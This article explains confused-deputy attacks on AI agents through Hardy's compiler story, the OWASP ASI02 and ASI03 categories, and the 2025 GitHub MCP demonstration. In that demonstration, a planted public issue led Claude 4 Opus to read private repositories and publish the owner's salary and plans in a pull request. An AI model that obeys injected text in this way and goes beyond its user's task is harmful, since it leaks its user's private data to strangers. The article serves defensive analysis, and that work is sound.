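# AI agents tricked into misusing their users' credentials: the GitHub, Supabase and ServiceNow cases

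## What is a confused deputy, and how does an AI agent become one?

A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer access rights tricks into misusing its own. The attacker needs only an input that the program will act on, not a password or a flaw in the access checks. The term dates from 1988, and the problem now matters for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as search, database queries or email. An agent usually works with its user's access rights, and it often reads text that strangers wrote. In 2025 researchers demonstrated three attacks that exploited this combination, all in test environments. One led a coding agent to publish data from a private repository on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Another led an assistant to copy secrets out of a database on the Supabase platform. In the third, agents inside ServiceNow, a system for workplace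 service requests, disclosed a restricted record.

### Hardy's compiler

The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a paper in *Operating Systems Review*. Hardy tells a story he calls "nearly true", from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX, and customers could name a file to receive its optional debugging output. It also kept a file of its own, (SYSX)STAT, with statistics on which language features people used. Customers had no right to write to that file, so Hardy's team gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write any file in its home directory, SYSX.

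The billing records were in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for its debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found the license, and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote Tymshare's billing data.

The system correctly checked that the compiler was allowed to write to BILL, but it never checked whether the customer was. Hardy rejects each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names outside the customer's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but somebody with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse BILL alone, but then somebody would have to revise the compiler every time a new sensitive file appeared. The code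 that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler received its license. To foresee that, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and the license, and could not specify to the operating system which one to use for a given file. The team's first remedy was a new system call for switching between these authorities, or "hats". The compiler could then request BILL on the customer's authority alone, and the request would properly fail. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and some rights did not involve files.

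Hardy came to favour capabilities as the remedy. A capability is a reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of just its name. A customer who isn't allowed to write to the billing file would have no capability for it, and so couldn't pass one to the compiler.

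Narrower rights can limit the damage a confused deputy does, but they don't stop it from misusing the rights it needs. The compiler needed access to STAT but had a license for all of SYSX. A license for STAT alone would have saved the billing file, but a customer could still have named STAT as the output file and wiped out the statistics. Hardy mentions this only in a parenthesis, as a warning to readers who hope to solve the problem without capabilities.

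Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call the underlying condition ambient authority, which is authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file by name without presenting a particular credential, and whether the request succeeds depends on which user the program runs as. The program therefore cannot use a right for one purpose and withhold it for another. Miller and colleagues add that removing ambient authority does not guarantee that a program is safe from confusion. A program that holds separate credentials but tries each one until the request succeeds is as easy to confuse as before, so it must also keep track of what each credential is for.

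### Agents, tools and credentials

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers run it inside host software that gives it a list of tools with a description of each. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The host runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes another request or a final answer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats the tool call as the point where security is decided, because that is when the model's output becomes an action in an outside system.

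Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic created for connecting models to outside tools and data. MCP's site compares it to a USB-C port because a developer builds the connection once and many applications can use it. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. The announcement of the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) puts downloads of MCP's main software kits at close to half a billion a month. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that were created between November 2024 and February 2026 and are in public MCP repositories.

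A tool that acts on an outside service needs a credential, which is a token, key or session that the service accepts as proof of who is acting and what they may do. A credential's scope is the set of resources and actions it allows. Usually the user grants the credential once, when connecting the tool, and the software attaches it to every later request, so the model does not pick a credential for each step. This is ambient authority again, since every call the model writes is sent with all of the credential's rights.

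Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, in which a service establishes who is making a request, from authorization, in which it determines whether policy allows the particular action. A valid token can authenticate a request but leave much of the authorization question open, because the request carries no record of whose words led the model to make it.

The host software could check each call before running it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of the agent frameworks LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex and of a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All of them let a developer choose which tools the model sees, but by default none checks whether the specific values in a call are authorized. In a test against a mock merchant system, LangChain's ordinary dispatch code received a fixed model output with a call to redirect payouts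 to an attacker's account, and it made the change. Developers can add a check themselves, and Stripe's remote service may have one that an audit of public code could not detect.

### Prompt injection

A model usually writes such a call because of prompt injection, in which it follows instructions placed in text it reads, although its user did not give them. The term comes from *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), a blog post about examples that Riley Goodside had published the day before. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to drop the task and output a taunt, and the model followed it, even when the prompt included a warning about such tricks.

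The problem is more serious when the instructions come from a third party. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), a post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where an applicant hides a line in the CV asking for approval. The applicant has no access to the system but writes text that it will process. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Mellafe Zuvic describes the attacker as someone who "controls content, not code". That content can be a web page, an email, a support ticket or the output of another tool.

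SQL injection is a similar problem that software developers have largely solved. An attacker types database commands into, say, a web form, and the database executes them. The fix is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the data separately so that the database cannot interpret the data as a command. David C argues that no such fix exists for language models, because a model receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token from all of it. Developers mark which text comes from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to give the user's words priority. But the markers are also tokens in that sequence, and the model has learned how much weight to give them, so nothing enforces the priority.

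Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well the markers work. They wrapped identical passages of neutral text in different markers and trained simple classifiers to identify the marker from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran the classifiers on text written in a user's style but marked as tool output. In four open models, the classifiers still rated it 76% to 88% likely to be user text. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent send away a file, the success rate rose from 2% when the injected request registered as least like a user's to 70% when it registered as most like one. All four models were of moderate size, between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to the largest systems.

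Some models resist far better than others. Mellafe Zuvic reports a sandboxed test of 27 models against injections that presented a dangerous action as part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action in 60% of trials on average and fifteen flagship models in 19%, though these figures count attempts rather than breaches. A preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted it. A low rate of attempts on a fixed set of attacks is limited evidence of resistance, because an attacker can keep rewording. Ye and colleagues cite work in which human testers routinely reached 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores, and they think the models scored well because they had memorised known attacks. At best, then, training makes a model less likely to obey a stranger's text, which falls short of the reliability that computer security requires of an access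 check.

### What the credential allows, what the attacker may do, what the task needs

To compare cases, we define an action as an operation on a resource, such as reading a particular file. We write *c* for the agent's credential, *u* for the attacker and *t* for the task the user set.

- R(c) is the set of actions that the credential allows.
- R(u) is the set of actions that the attacker may perform with their own access.
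- N(t) is the set of actions that the task needs.

An exploit is an action *a*, with *a* ∈ R(c) and *a* ∉ R(u), that the agent performs because the attacker chose it through text the agent read. The attacker's choice is a necessary condition because an agent that publishes a private file by mistake also performs an action in R(c) and outside R(u), but nobody has used it as a deputy. A leak also requires an output channel, which is somewhere the agent can write and the attacker can read.

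Suppose a small firm has an agent whose credential lets it read and write three files. Anyone can add messages to *inbox*, but only the firm can read it. *Accounts* is private. *Notices* is a public page that only the firm can edit. The agent's task is to read the new messages and post a summary on *notices*.

| Action | In R(c) | In R(u) | In N(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read *inbox* | yes | no | yes |
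| Add to *inbox* | yes | yes | no |
| Read *accounts* | yes | no | no |
| Change *accounts* | yes | no | no |
| Read *notices* | yes | yes | no |
| Change *notices* | yes | no | yes |

The attacker adds a message asking for the contents of *accounts* to go into the summary. The agent reads *inbox*, as its task requires, and if it follows the message, it then reads *accounts*. This is already an exploit, but nothing has leaked yet because the figures are only in the model's context. They leak when the agent posts its summary on *notices*, where the attacker can read it. If the summary had gone to a private file, the attacker would have learned nothing. However, a message asking the agent to empty *accounts* would do harm even if the attacker couldn't see any of the agent's output.

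Suppose the firm follows the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the rights its present task needs, so that R(c) shrinks to N(t). The service then refuses the request to read *accounts*, and the leak fails. The attacker can still influence the public page's contents, because changing *notices* is in N(t) and outside R(u). If the task were instead to look up each invoice that a message mentions and post whether the firm has paid it, reading *accounts* would belong to N(t), and the same message could leak the file without any surplus rights. Hardy's statistics file is an example of the same problem.

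Even this second task never needs the whole of *accounts* on a public page. If actions were defined more finely, for example as "post a payment status and nothing else", the leak would fall outside N(t). But scopes are seldom that fine. The Stripe keys in Mellafe Zuvic's audit, for example, limit the kinds of operation an agent can perform but don't control individual payments. In what follows, R(c) therefore means what real credentials can express, which is mostly operations and resources.

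The closest published definition, in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), is that a confused deputy attack occurs when the agent has permission to reach a resource and the logged-in user who made the request does not. An example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. This involves the same gap in rights as R(c) and R(u), but the attacker is the agent's own user. In the three demonstrations of 2025, the attacker writes text that the agent reads while working for someone else. The paper classes that as indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and the action does not serve the user's objective. The attacks here need both the injected instruction and the gap in rights. Without the gap, an attacker would gain nothing that they could not get directly.

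### Stolen credentials and broken authentication

A confused deputy attack is different from token theft, and the two call for different defences. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of multi-agent systems, lists them as separate threats. In token theft, the attacker obtains the credential and uses it from somewhere else. A service can respond by tying tokens to one device, letting them expire quickly, or watching for requests from unfamiliar places. These measures do little against a confused deputy, because the agent still holds its token and sends the requests itself, from the usual machine and account. Replacing the token doesn't stop the attack either, since the agent will use the new one in the same way. A confused deputy can also lead to token theft if the data it gives away includes tokens.

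Authentication has not failed either, since the service identifies the agent correctly rather than accepting a false identity. The July 2026 version of MCP tightened the login rules. According to Model Context Protocol, client software must now verify which authorization server sent a login response, and may not reuse one server's client credentials at another. These changes close holes in the login process but do not protect a properly connected agent that reads a hostile message. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) uses "confused deputy" for a different weakness, one in MCP proxy servers.

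### Where the comparison with the compiler strains

Hardy's customer supplied a file name, which changed where the compiler wrote its output but not the compiler's task. Text that reaches an AI agent can also supply the goal, including which tool to call, what to look for and where to send the result. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data through web requests, the ambiguity with an agent is over what its principal (the party with authority) intended, rather than over which principal the deputy is serving, as in the traditional case.

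This weakens capabilities as a remedy. They would stop an attacker from getting at a file merely by naming it, because the attacker has no capability to pass along. But if the user has given the agent a capability for *accounts* because a task needs it, the agent must use it only for that purpose, as Miller and colleagues require. Most agents rely on the model to ensure this, and the injected text has just changed the purpose the model is working toward. David C concludes that a classical confused deputy can be repaired but a language model is "inherently confusable", and so advises designers to limit the possible damage with safeguards outside the model.

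The compiler and the AI agent also differ in who starts them. Hardy's customer ran the compiler himself, so switching hats worked, because the request for BILL failed under the customer's own authority. An agent's attacker waits for someone else to run the agent. Even if the agent acts strictly on that user's authority, the attack succeeds, because the user is entitled to read the private data. The action should be limited by the rights of whoever wrote the text. David C passes on a rule to that effect, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing a party's information drops to that party's privileges. In the three-file example, an agent under this rule could no longer read *accounts* or post the summary once it had opened the attacker's message.

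## How does OWASP separate tool misuse from identity and privilege abuse?

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, defines tool misuse (ASI02) as harm that an agent does with a legitimate tool while staying within its authorized privileges. Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) covers attacks that work through privileges the agent inherited, cached or escalated. The distinction is easy to apply to an agent that deletes the wrong records, or to one that picks up another agent's token. It is much harder to apply to a confused deputy, an agent tricked into misusing its user's token, because the agent stays within its privileges, as in ASI02, but has also inherited them, as in ASI03.

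### How OWASP made the list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is best known for its ranking of risks to web applications. Its GenAI Security Project, an open community of specialists, applied the same format to language models and then to agents, publishing the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), over 100 researchers, practitioners and technology providers contributed during more than a year of work. A review board then evaluated the list. Its members came from bodies such as the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, also mentions a public consultation that included the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, JPMorgan and Airbus.

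The ten categories are agent goal hijack (ASI01), tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04), unexpected code execution (ASI05), memory and context poisoning (ASI06), insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07), cascading failures (ASI08), human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) and rogue agents (ASI10). "ASI" stands for Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group that wrote the list.

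One attack can fall into several of these categories. Injected text that changes an agent's goal is already goal hijack, and what the agent does next may also be tool misuse. Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues write in *OWASP ASI02*, a guide from the AI evaluation company Galileo, that prompt injection is often the trigger for tool misuse.

### Tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02)

ASI02 concerns agents that misuse legitimate tools because of prompt injection, misalignment, unsafe delegation or ambiguous instructions. This misuse can leak data, manipulate output or hijack a workflow. Bhavsar and colleagues report that OWASP limits the category to cases where the agent "operates within its authorized privileges" and applies a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way, such as deleting valuable data.

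No attacker is necessary. An agent that calls an expensive service in an endless loop belongs here, and so does one that misreads a vague request. Bhavsar and colleagues list seven attack patterns from OWASP:

- Someone alters a tool's description so that the agent calls it with harmful parameters.
- A document with hidden instructions redirects the agent to a legitimate tool.
- A tool has broader permissions than the task requires.
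- The agent queries an internal system and forwards the results outside.
- A malicious tool has a name close to that of a trusted one.
- A series of individually harmless calls evades security monitoring.
- The agent uses an approved tool in a permitted way but on a ruinous scale.

Sotiropoulos gives an example of an agent that deletes and leaks data even though every call it makes is within policy. One of its tools accepts requests in ordinary language, such as one to clear out old items and summarise them. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat current records as old, so it deletes them. It then uses its permitted email tool to send the summary and the affected data to an outside address.

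Bhavsar and colleagues describe a banking scenario that is a confused deputy, though they don't call it one. A wealth-management agent can query every client's portfolio and write to a shared analytics table. An attacker posing as a new relationship manager asks it to copy the richest clients' holdings into that table, supposedly for an onboarding dashboard. The agent's credential allows both steps. The attacker has no access to the portfolios, so gets the data through the shared table. As in the definition by Siu and colleagues, the attacker instructs the agent directly instead of planting text for it to find. The scenario is Galileo's own, but it shows that at least some practitioners classify a confused deputy as ASI02.

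OWASP recommends eight mitigations, which Velida, in *Preventing Tool Misuse in AI Agents*, quotes and tries out on a personal health-data assistant:

- Give each tool its own least-privilege profile, for example read-only queries for a database.
- Authenticate each tool call, and ask a person to confirm destructive or high-impact ones.
- Run tools in a sandbox that can reach only approved network addresses.
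- Place a checkpoint outside the model, which OWASP calls an "intent gate", to validate each call's purpose and arguments before it runs.
- Cap the cost or number of calls.
- Issue temporary credentials tied to a session.
- Check that a tool name refers to the intended tool, and that the call makes sense as well as being well formed.
- Log every call and watch for unusual sequences, such as a database read followed by an external transfer.

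Most of these controls apply to individual tool calls. Velida's assistant, for instance, has twelve read-only tools, and its date-range tools reject any request for more than 365 days. The limit is in both the tool's description, which the model can see, and its code, so a model tricked into ignoring the description still can't exceed it.

### Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03)

ASI03 covers how agents acquire rights and pass them on. Velida's *Preventing Identity and Privilege Abuse in AI Agents* summarises OWASP's definition as the exploitation of trust and delegation to escalate access and bypass controls. An attacker can manipulate a chain of delegation, an inherited role or the agent's context, which includes cached credentials and conversation history. "Identity" means both the agent's defined persona and the tokens or keys that represent it. An agent without its own identity works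 in what OWASP calls an attribution gap. The service can identify only the user or the host application, so nobody can give the agent narrower rights than that user or application has.

Two vendors' guides, PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* and one from SecureFlag, together describe five examples from OWASP's entry on identity and privilege abuse. A powerful agent gives a worker agent its full access when the worker needs only a little. An agent keeps credentials in memory, and a later session misuses them. A low-privilege agent relays plausible instructions to a high-privilege one, which carries them out. Permissions change partway through a workflow, but the agent continues on the earlier approval. A fake agent uses a trusted-sounding name such as "Admin Helper".

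The confused deputy appears in OWASP's third example, cross-agent trust exploitation. The deputy is a high-privilege agent, and the party with fewer rights is another agent. Sotiropoulos uses "confused deputy" for a slightly different arrangement. A developer's assistant holds a powerful GitHub token, which leaks during a handoff to a lower-privilege agent that coordinates the work. An attacker sends the second agent a crafted request, and it uses the token to make a private repository public or to delete it. Here the deputy is the low-privilege agent, which should never have had the token.

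*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which announced the list, gives another kind of example of ASI03, in which leaked credentials let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. A leaked credential is closer to token theft than to a confused deputy.

The mitigations for ASI03 mostly concern credentials. Velida quotes OWASP's advice to issue "short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens per task" and to give every agent its own identity. OWASP also advises developers to separate sessions and wipe an agent's state between tasks, which it expects to reduce "Cross-Repository Data Exfiltration", among other attacks. It recommends that a central policy engine re-verify each privileged step, that a person approve irreversible ones, and that administrators watch for agents that gain permissions indirectly through delegation.

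Two further OWASP recommendations are relevant when an agent needs broad rights. OWASP advises developers to bind a token to a signed statement of intent that includes the subject, audience, purpose and session, and to reject any use that doesn't match. It also advises them to bind permissions to a purpose and a duration as well as to a resource. Such a token would carry some of the information that an ordinary token lacks. Common tools are far from this, as Velida's assistant shows. Its token identifies the agent and the database, but any valid token can be used for any operation that the agent's database role allows, whatever the user asked for. Purpose binding would also have to happen before the agent reads untrusted text, because if the model generates the statement of purpose afterwards, an injection can change that too.

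### Whose privileges count?

The boundary sentence in ASI02 keeps an agent that acts within its privileges in that category. Misuse involving privilege escalation or an inherited credential goes to ASI03, which Sotiropoulos summarises as privilege escalation and impersonation through cached credentials, inherited roles or unintended delegated scopes.

When a single agent holds its user's token and follows instructions in text written by an attacker, it performs an action that is in R(c), the set its credential allows, but outside R(u), the set the attacker could perform alone. If escalation is measured against the agent's rights, there is none, and the case is ASI02. But the attacker has gained access to something new, which is what privilege escalation usually means in computer security. Every confused deputy exploit is by definition within the agent's rights and outside the attacker's,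 so applying the rule to these cases requires specifying whose privileges count.

"Inheritance" is just as ambiguous. The user connected the tool and approved the token, so the token's rights are authorized privileges, but they are also the user's rights, all of which the agent has inherited. OWASP's examples don't resolve this, because the one that names the confused deputy involves two agents, and here there is only one agent and a piece of text.

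The contributors ran into the same difficulty while drafting. *Update ASI02_Tool_Misuse_and_Exploitation .md*, M and Goodman's first draft of the ASI02 entry, included a "Cross-Agent Confused Deputy", in which one agent convinces another to execute privileged tasks. A reviewer thought it was more of an identity problem, and a reply proposed a test. If agent A acted as a different principal, for example with a fake token or a spoofed identity, it is an identity problem. If A only persuaded agent B to do something B was already authorized to do, it is tool misuse. If both happened and the spoofing made the misuse possible, identity is the primary cause.

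This test is clearer than the published boundary. It would put a single agent with its user's token firmly under ASI02, because whoever wrote the injected text persuades the agent without impersonating anyone. But OWASP placed the cross-agent confused deputy under ASI03, even though the high-privilege agent in that example may be doing only what it is authorized to do. Either OWASP counts the low-privilege agent's gain as escalation, in which case a stranger's gain should count too, or it treats trust between agents as a special case.

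The draft's reviewers found other overlaps. One reviewer marked least privilege for tools as ASI03 material, and an author replied that it should stay in ASI02, perhaps with a cross-reference. Least privilege is now a mitigation for both categories. ASI02 includes over-privileged tool access among its patterns, although ASI03's narrow tokens are also meant to remove excess rights. Bhavsar and colleagues' description of ASI02 lists privilege escalation as one way memory and delegation contribute to misuse.

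Researchers who have since applied the list interpret ASI03 in different ways. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of how to secure coding agents, places a single agent under ASI03 because such agents "commonly inherit permissive system user credentials". On that reading, holding the user's token is enough to create the risk. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) applies ASI03 much more narrowly, to agents that elevate their privileges, bypass authorization checks or assume a forged identity. Under its audit procedure, an auditor looks for a false or unverified claim to authority, traces it to a source such as poisoned memory or an invalid delegation, and checks whether the agent then exceeded its expected permissions. An agent that uses a valid token for actions the token allows would usually pass, unless the auditor had set the expected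 permissions more narrowly than the token's. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes ASI03 as abuse in delegation chains between agents, which may reflect that paper's subject.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, allows several OWASP codes on one record. That seems the better practice for a confused deputy, because a developer who picks only one label could easily neglect a repair. Under ASI02 a developer would check what the agent does with a tool, and under ASI03 they would ask why the agent's token allowed so much.

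### From T2, T3 and Excessive Agency to the present lists

OWASP distinguished the two categories before it released the Top 10, in a 2025 guide to agentic threats with separate entries for Tool Misuse (T2) and Privilege Compromise (T3). *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025), which applies that guide to cars with AI agents on board, describes T2 as an attacker steering an agent's use of tools, often within the agent's allowed permissions. T3 arises when weak boundaries or misconfigured delegation let an agent "or an external actor" perform actions meant for a more privileged role, for instance through inherited permissions. Because T3 includes external actors, the attacker's gain can count as a compromise of privilege, so a confused deputy fitted both of the older entries too. OWASP revised the guide to version 1.1 when it released the Top 10, to keep the two consistent. ASI02 also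 absorbed parts of other threats. Bhavsar and colleagues map it to T4, on overloaded resources, and T16, on the abuse of protocols between agents.

Both categories also derive from Excessive Agency, an entry in OWASP's separate Top 10 for LLM Applications. SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* defines it as giving an AI system more functionality, permissions or autonomy than necessary. Bhavsar and colleagues say that ASI02 extends the mitigations for Excessive Agency to plans with many steps and tools, while PointGuard AI calls ASI03 its "agentic evolution". Excessive Agency describes a system before anything has gone wrong, so an agent whose R(c) is larger than N(t), the set of actions its task needs, has excessive permissions even if nobody exploits them. ASI02 and ASI03 describe what happens once something does go wrong, so they need a boundary between them.

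In August 2026 OWASP published a new edition of the LLM list, which moved Excessive Agency from sixth place to third. According to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by a security-testing company, incident data now accounts for 25% of the ranking's weight, and a community vote still accounts for most of the rest. The data came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. These databases include flaws that researchers found and reported, so the figures are not a count of attacks on real victims.

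The vote and the incident data sometimes disagreed. Prompt injection kept first place, although recorded incidents supported it less than the vote did, as the title of Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* indicates. One possible reason is that a database entry may record the harmful action but omit the text that led to it. The two sources agreed most clearly on Excessive Agency, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026 What's New*, a review by the web security company Invicti.

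This is good evidence that agents with too much access are a practical problem. It can't show how much of the problem is ASI02 and how much is ASI03, because Excessive Agency includes the conditions for both. Kumar and colleagues assigned agentic codes to the 451 records in their registry that involve software agents, but they don't treat the totals as a measure of how common each risk is. They derived the codes partly by automatic rules, and the categories overlap.

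## How did a public GitHub issue make an agent publish private repository data?

On 26 May 2025 the Zurich security company Invariant Labs showed that a stranger could use someone's public GitHub project to get information from their private ones. The stranger files an issue (a bug report or request) on the public project. When the owner asks an AI agent to look through the issues, the agent follows instructions in the stranger's text, reads the private projects and publishes what it finds. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, describes the attack, which the researchers carried out on demo repositories.

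### The demonstration

A GitHub repository holds a project's files and their history. Anyone can read a public repository and file issues on it, but only the owner and invited collaborators can see a private one. GitHub's official MCP server gives an agent tools for working with repositories, such as reading files and issues or opening a pull request, which is a proposed change that maintainers can accept or reject.

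The demo account, ukend0464, had a public repository called *pacman* containing a simple version of the arcade game. The account also had several private repositories that held personal projects and sensitive information about the owner.

The researchers first played the attacker and filed an issue on *pacman* that read like a suggestion from an admirer. They asked for a section about the author in the project's README (its introductory page), based on the READMEs of all the author's repositories. They also asked for a list of everything else the author was working on, and said the author didn't care about privacy.

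In his blog post *GitHub MCP Exploited*, which has the same title as Invariant's, Willison considers the request for the author's other repositories the key to the attack. The attacker did not have to know their names, or even that any private ones existed, because the agent's credential covered them and the agent could find them itself. Hardy's customer, by contrast, had to learn the name of the billing file before he could overwrite it.

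Acting as the owner, the researchers asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, to look at the open issues on *pacman*. The agent found the planted issue and followed its instructions. It read the private repositories, wrote the new material and opened a pull request on *pacman*. The pull request disclosed the names of private projects, including one called Jupiter Star, along with the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

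Nobody had to accept the pull request for the information to leak. Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the README had not changed yet, but that everyone can see a proposed change to a public repository.

The owner had a chance to stop the agent, because Claude Desktop by default asks the user to confirm each tool call. The attack works only if the owner approves the calls without reading them or has turned confirmations off. Invariant says many users choose "Always Allow".

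There is good evidence that the attack worked, because Invariant published the full chat and a record of the tool calls, and left the *pacman* repository public. Invariant did not publish a success rate, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the same issue would work on the same model. DevClass and heise online both relied on Invariant's account, so their coverage doesn't add a second test.

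### Who chose each action

The GitHub MCP server needs a credential to act on an account. In mid-2025 GitHub told people who ran the server on their own computers to create a personal access token, a key that software uses in place of a password, and to enable whatever permissions they "feel comfortable granting" their AI tools. Since the agent read the private repositories, the demo token must have covered them as well as *pacman*. The owner authorised this access when connecting the server.

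In the table, R(c) is again what the owner's token allows, R(u) is what the attacker could do alone, and N(t) is what the owner's task needs.

| Action | Credential used | Who chose it | In R(c) | In R(u) | In N(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File the issue on *pacman* | attacker's own login | attacker | yes | yes | no |
| Read the open issues | owner's token | owner | yes | yes | yes |
| Find and read private repositories | owner's token | attacker, through the issue | yes | no | no |
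| Open a pull request on *pacman* | owner's token | attacker, through the issue | yes | yes | no |
| Read the pull request | none needed | attacker | yes | yes | no |

Only the reads of private repositories meet the definition of an exploit, because they are in R(c) but outside R(u), and the attacker's text caused them. The attacker described these reads only in general terms and left the model to work out which repositories to open. GitHub can issue tokens limited to particular repositories, and the reads would have failed with a token limited to *pacman*.

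The pull request turned the reads into a leak, but opening one is within R(u). Even an outsider can propose a change to a public repository, though from their own copy and under their own name. A check on whether this call was permitted would therefore have passed it. The harm came from the contents of the pull request, and a check could have detected that only by tracking where the text had come from.

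The size of N(t) depends on how the owner words the request. In Invariant's example, the owner only asked the agent to look at the issues, which did not require a pull request. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes a developer who asks the agent to check and fix issues. That agent would need to propose changes, so a setting that blocked pull requests would interfere with legitimate work.

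### Why Invariant called the problem architectural

Invariant called its finding a critical vulnerability affecting GitHub's MCP integration, but said the server's code had no flaw. In earlier attacks on MCP, known as tool poisoning, the attacker tampered with a tool. In this attack, the untampered tools returned the issue, the private files and the confirmation of the pull request just as their developers intended.

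The server could not distinguish the attack from ordinary use. If the owner had asked the agent to summarize all their projects, the server would have received the same requests with the same token. Only the text that prompted the requests differed, and that text was in the agent's context on the user's computer. Invariant concluded that developers had to solve the problem in the system around the agent, and that GitHub could not solve it alone by patching the server.

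Willison describes the danger as a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. He had worried about users who connected several MCP servers, each of which supplied one of these. GitHub's server supplied all three. According to GitHub's (2026) documentation for version 1.4.0, it still does by default, giving the agent the tools for repositories, issues and pull requests together. A read-only option removes the tools that make changes.

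Invariant sells protection for agents, so it benefits if customers believe that GitHub can't fix the problem. It discovered the attack with its own security analyser, and the post promotes two of its products, Guardrails and MCP-scan, including a Guardrails rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. Still, the central argument doesn't depend on the products, because anyone can verify what information the server receives with a request.

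Two of Invariant's claims go further than its evidence. Invariant says the vulnerability affects any agent that uses the server, whatever the model. Every such agent can receive a malicious issue, but models differ widely in how often they follow the instructions in one, and Invariant showed the result for one model in one application. Invariant also goes too far in saying that server-side changes can't resolve the problem. The server can't determine why a model requests a private file, but it controls which text it passes to the model, so GitHub could withhold a stranger's issue before the agent reads it.

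GitHub seems to have said little about the demonstration at the time. In *Exfil through an approved tool*, the project page of a logging tool, akhilesharora reports finding no response from the company. The page adds that a user raised the matter again in August 2025 and got no official reply, and that the case has no CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly disclosed software flaw. The page is a weak source for what GitHub did internally, but the lack of a CVE fits Invariant's view that the server had no bug to register.

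### Secret scanning and hidden text

In August 2025, GitHub began scanning tool calls on its hosted version of the server for secrets, such as tokens and keys, when the calls involve public repositories. The scanner blocks any call in which it recognises a secret, but most users can override the block. GitHub gave prompt injection as one of its reasons, since text in a public issue could trick an agent into pasting a credential into a tool call. According to GitHub's documentation, the protection also covers private repositories whose owners pay for its Advanced Security product.

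Scanning would not have stopped Invariant's demonstration, because a project name, a relocation plan and a salary are not credentials. GitHub acknowledged in the announcement that the feature "won't stop non-secret data leaks". Scanning could still have prevented a worse outcome. If one of the private READMEs had contained an access key, the agent might have published that too, and the attacker could then have logged in without the agent.

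In September 2025, GitHub made the hosted server generally available, with a login method that uses short-lived, automatically renewed credentials instead of personal access tokens (GitHub, 2025). This protects against token theft but not against a confused deputy.

GitHub (2025) announced the next changes in December 2025. Before passing the text of issues and pull requests to a model, the server now removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and parts of code blocks that a web page would not display. GitHub gives the example of a hidden request for a list of the user's private repositories. This blocks one way of hiding an attack from human readers, but it would not remove the text of Invariant's issue, which was in ordinary visible English.

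### Lockdown mode

The December release also introduced lockdown mode, the measure that comes closest to addressing the demonstrated attack. When it is on, the server checks whether the author of an item in a public repository has push access, the right to change the repository's files directly. If the author lacks it, the server returns an error when an agent requests their issue or pull request, and it removes their comments and reviews from its results. Private repositories are unaffected. The attacker had no push access to *pacman*, so in lockdown mode the agent would have received an error instead of the planted issue's instructions.

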